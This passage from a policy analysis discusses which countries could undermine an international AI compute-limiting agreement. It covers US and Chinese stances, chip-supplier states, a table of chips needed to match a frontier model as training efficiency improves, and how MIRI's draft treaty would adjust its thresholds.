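On the same day, Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global AI rules, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). This fits Trump's position in September, when Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) described him as seeing AI mainly as a contest with China. Xi's call commits China to little while Washington refuses, and nobody has yet tested whether China would accept inspectors.

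### Which outsiders could defeat an agreement

China could defeat an agreement today by staying out. It has skilled researchers, plenty of electricity and its own chip factories, and no supplier can stop it completely. The same is true of the United States, which is why most proposals begin with these two countries.

The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea each supply an essential part of the chip industry. Any of them could do great damage from outside a coalition by selling to whoever wanted to buy, even if it trained no large models itself. A coalition would need all three, but they depend heavily on the United States for their security or trade, which should make them easier to bring in than China.

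Other countries have about 18% of the world's AI computing capacity, or roughly 3.6 million H100-equivalents. One per cent of that capacity could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about six weeks. Several rich countries could therefore train a large model with chips they already have, although some of those chips belong to American companies, which must obey American law. An embargo would hurt these countries later, when they needed new chips.

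Small countries become a danger only if dangerous models need much less computing. The table shows how many H100-equivalents an outsider would need to match GPT-6 Astra in a one-year training run, if the chips ran at 40% of their rated 8-bit speed. The middle column assumes, as earlier, that computing needs fall threefold each year. The last column uses Parshall's assumption of a 50% yearly improvement under a treaty.

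| Years from now | Chips needed if methods improve threefold a year | Chips needed if methods improve by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38,000 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,200 | 17,000 |
| 4 | 470 | 7,500 |
| 6 | 52 | 3,300 |

At the faster rate, seven ordinary servers would be enough to cross the line after six years. No embargo could keep so few servers out of a country, so almost any state, and many companies, could then cross it. At the slower rate, an outsider would still need thousands of chips, which a coalition that controlled the factories would have a fair chance of withholding. The number of countries that must join therefore depends heavily on whether members can slow research into better methods, including research they publish openly.

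The danger grows with the number of capable outsiders, even if each is unlikely to act. If two countries could build a forbidden model and each had an independent 5% chance of doing so within ten years, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 10%. With twenty such countries, it would be about 64%.

If methods improved unexpectedly, MIRI's draft would let the coalition's technical body lower the thresholds immediately for 30 days, unless the governing council objected. This would keep the thresholds current as the technology changed. But each reduction would bring more laboratories and ordinary businesses under inspection, including in countries that had joined when the rules affected only a handful of giant data centres. Some of those countries might then decide they were better off outside the coalition.
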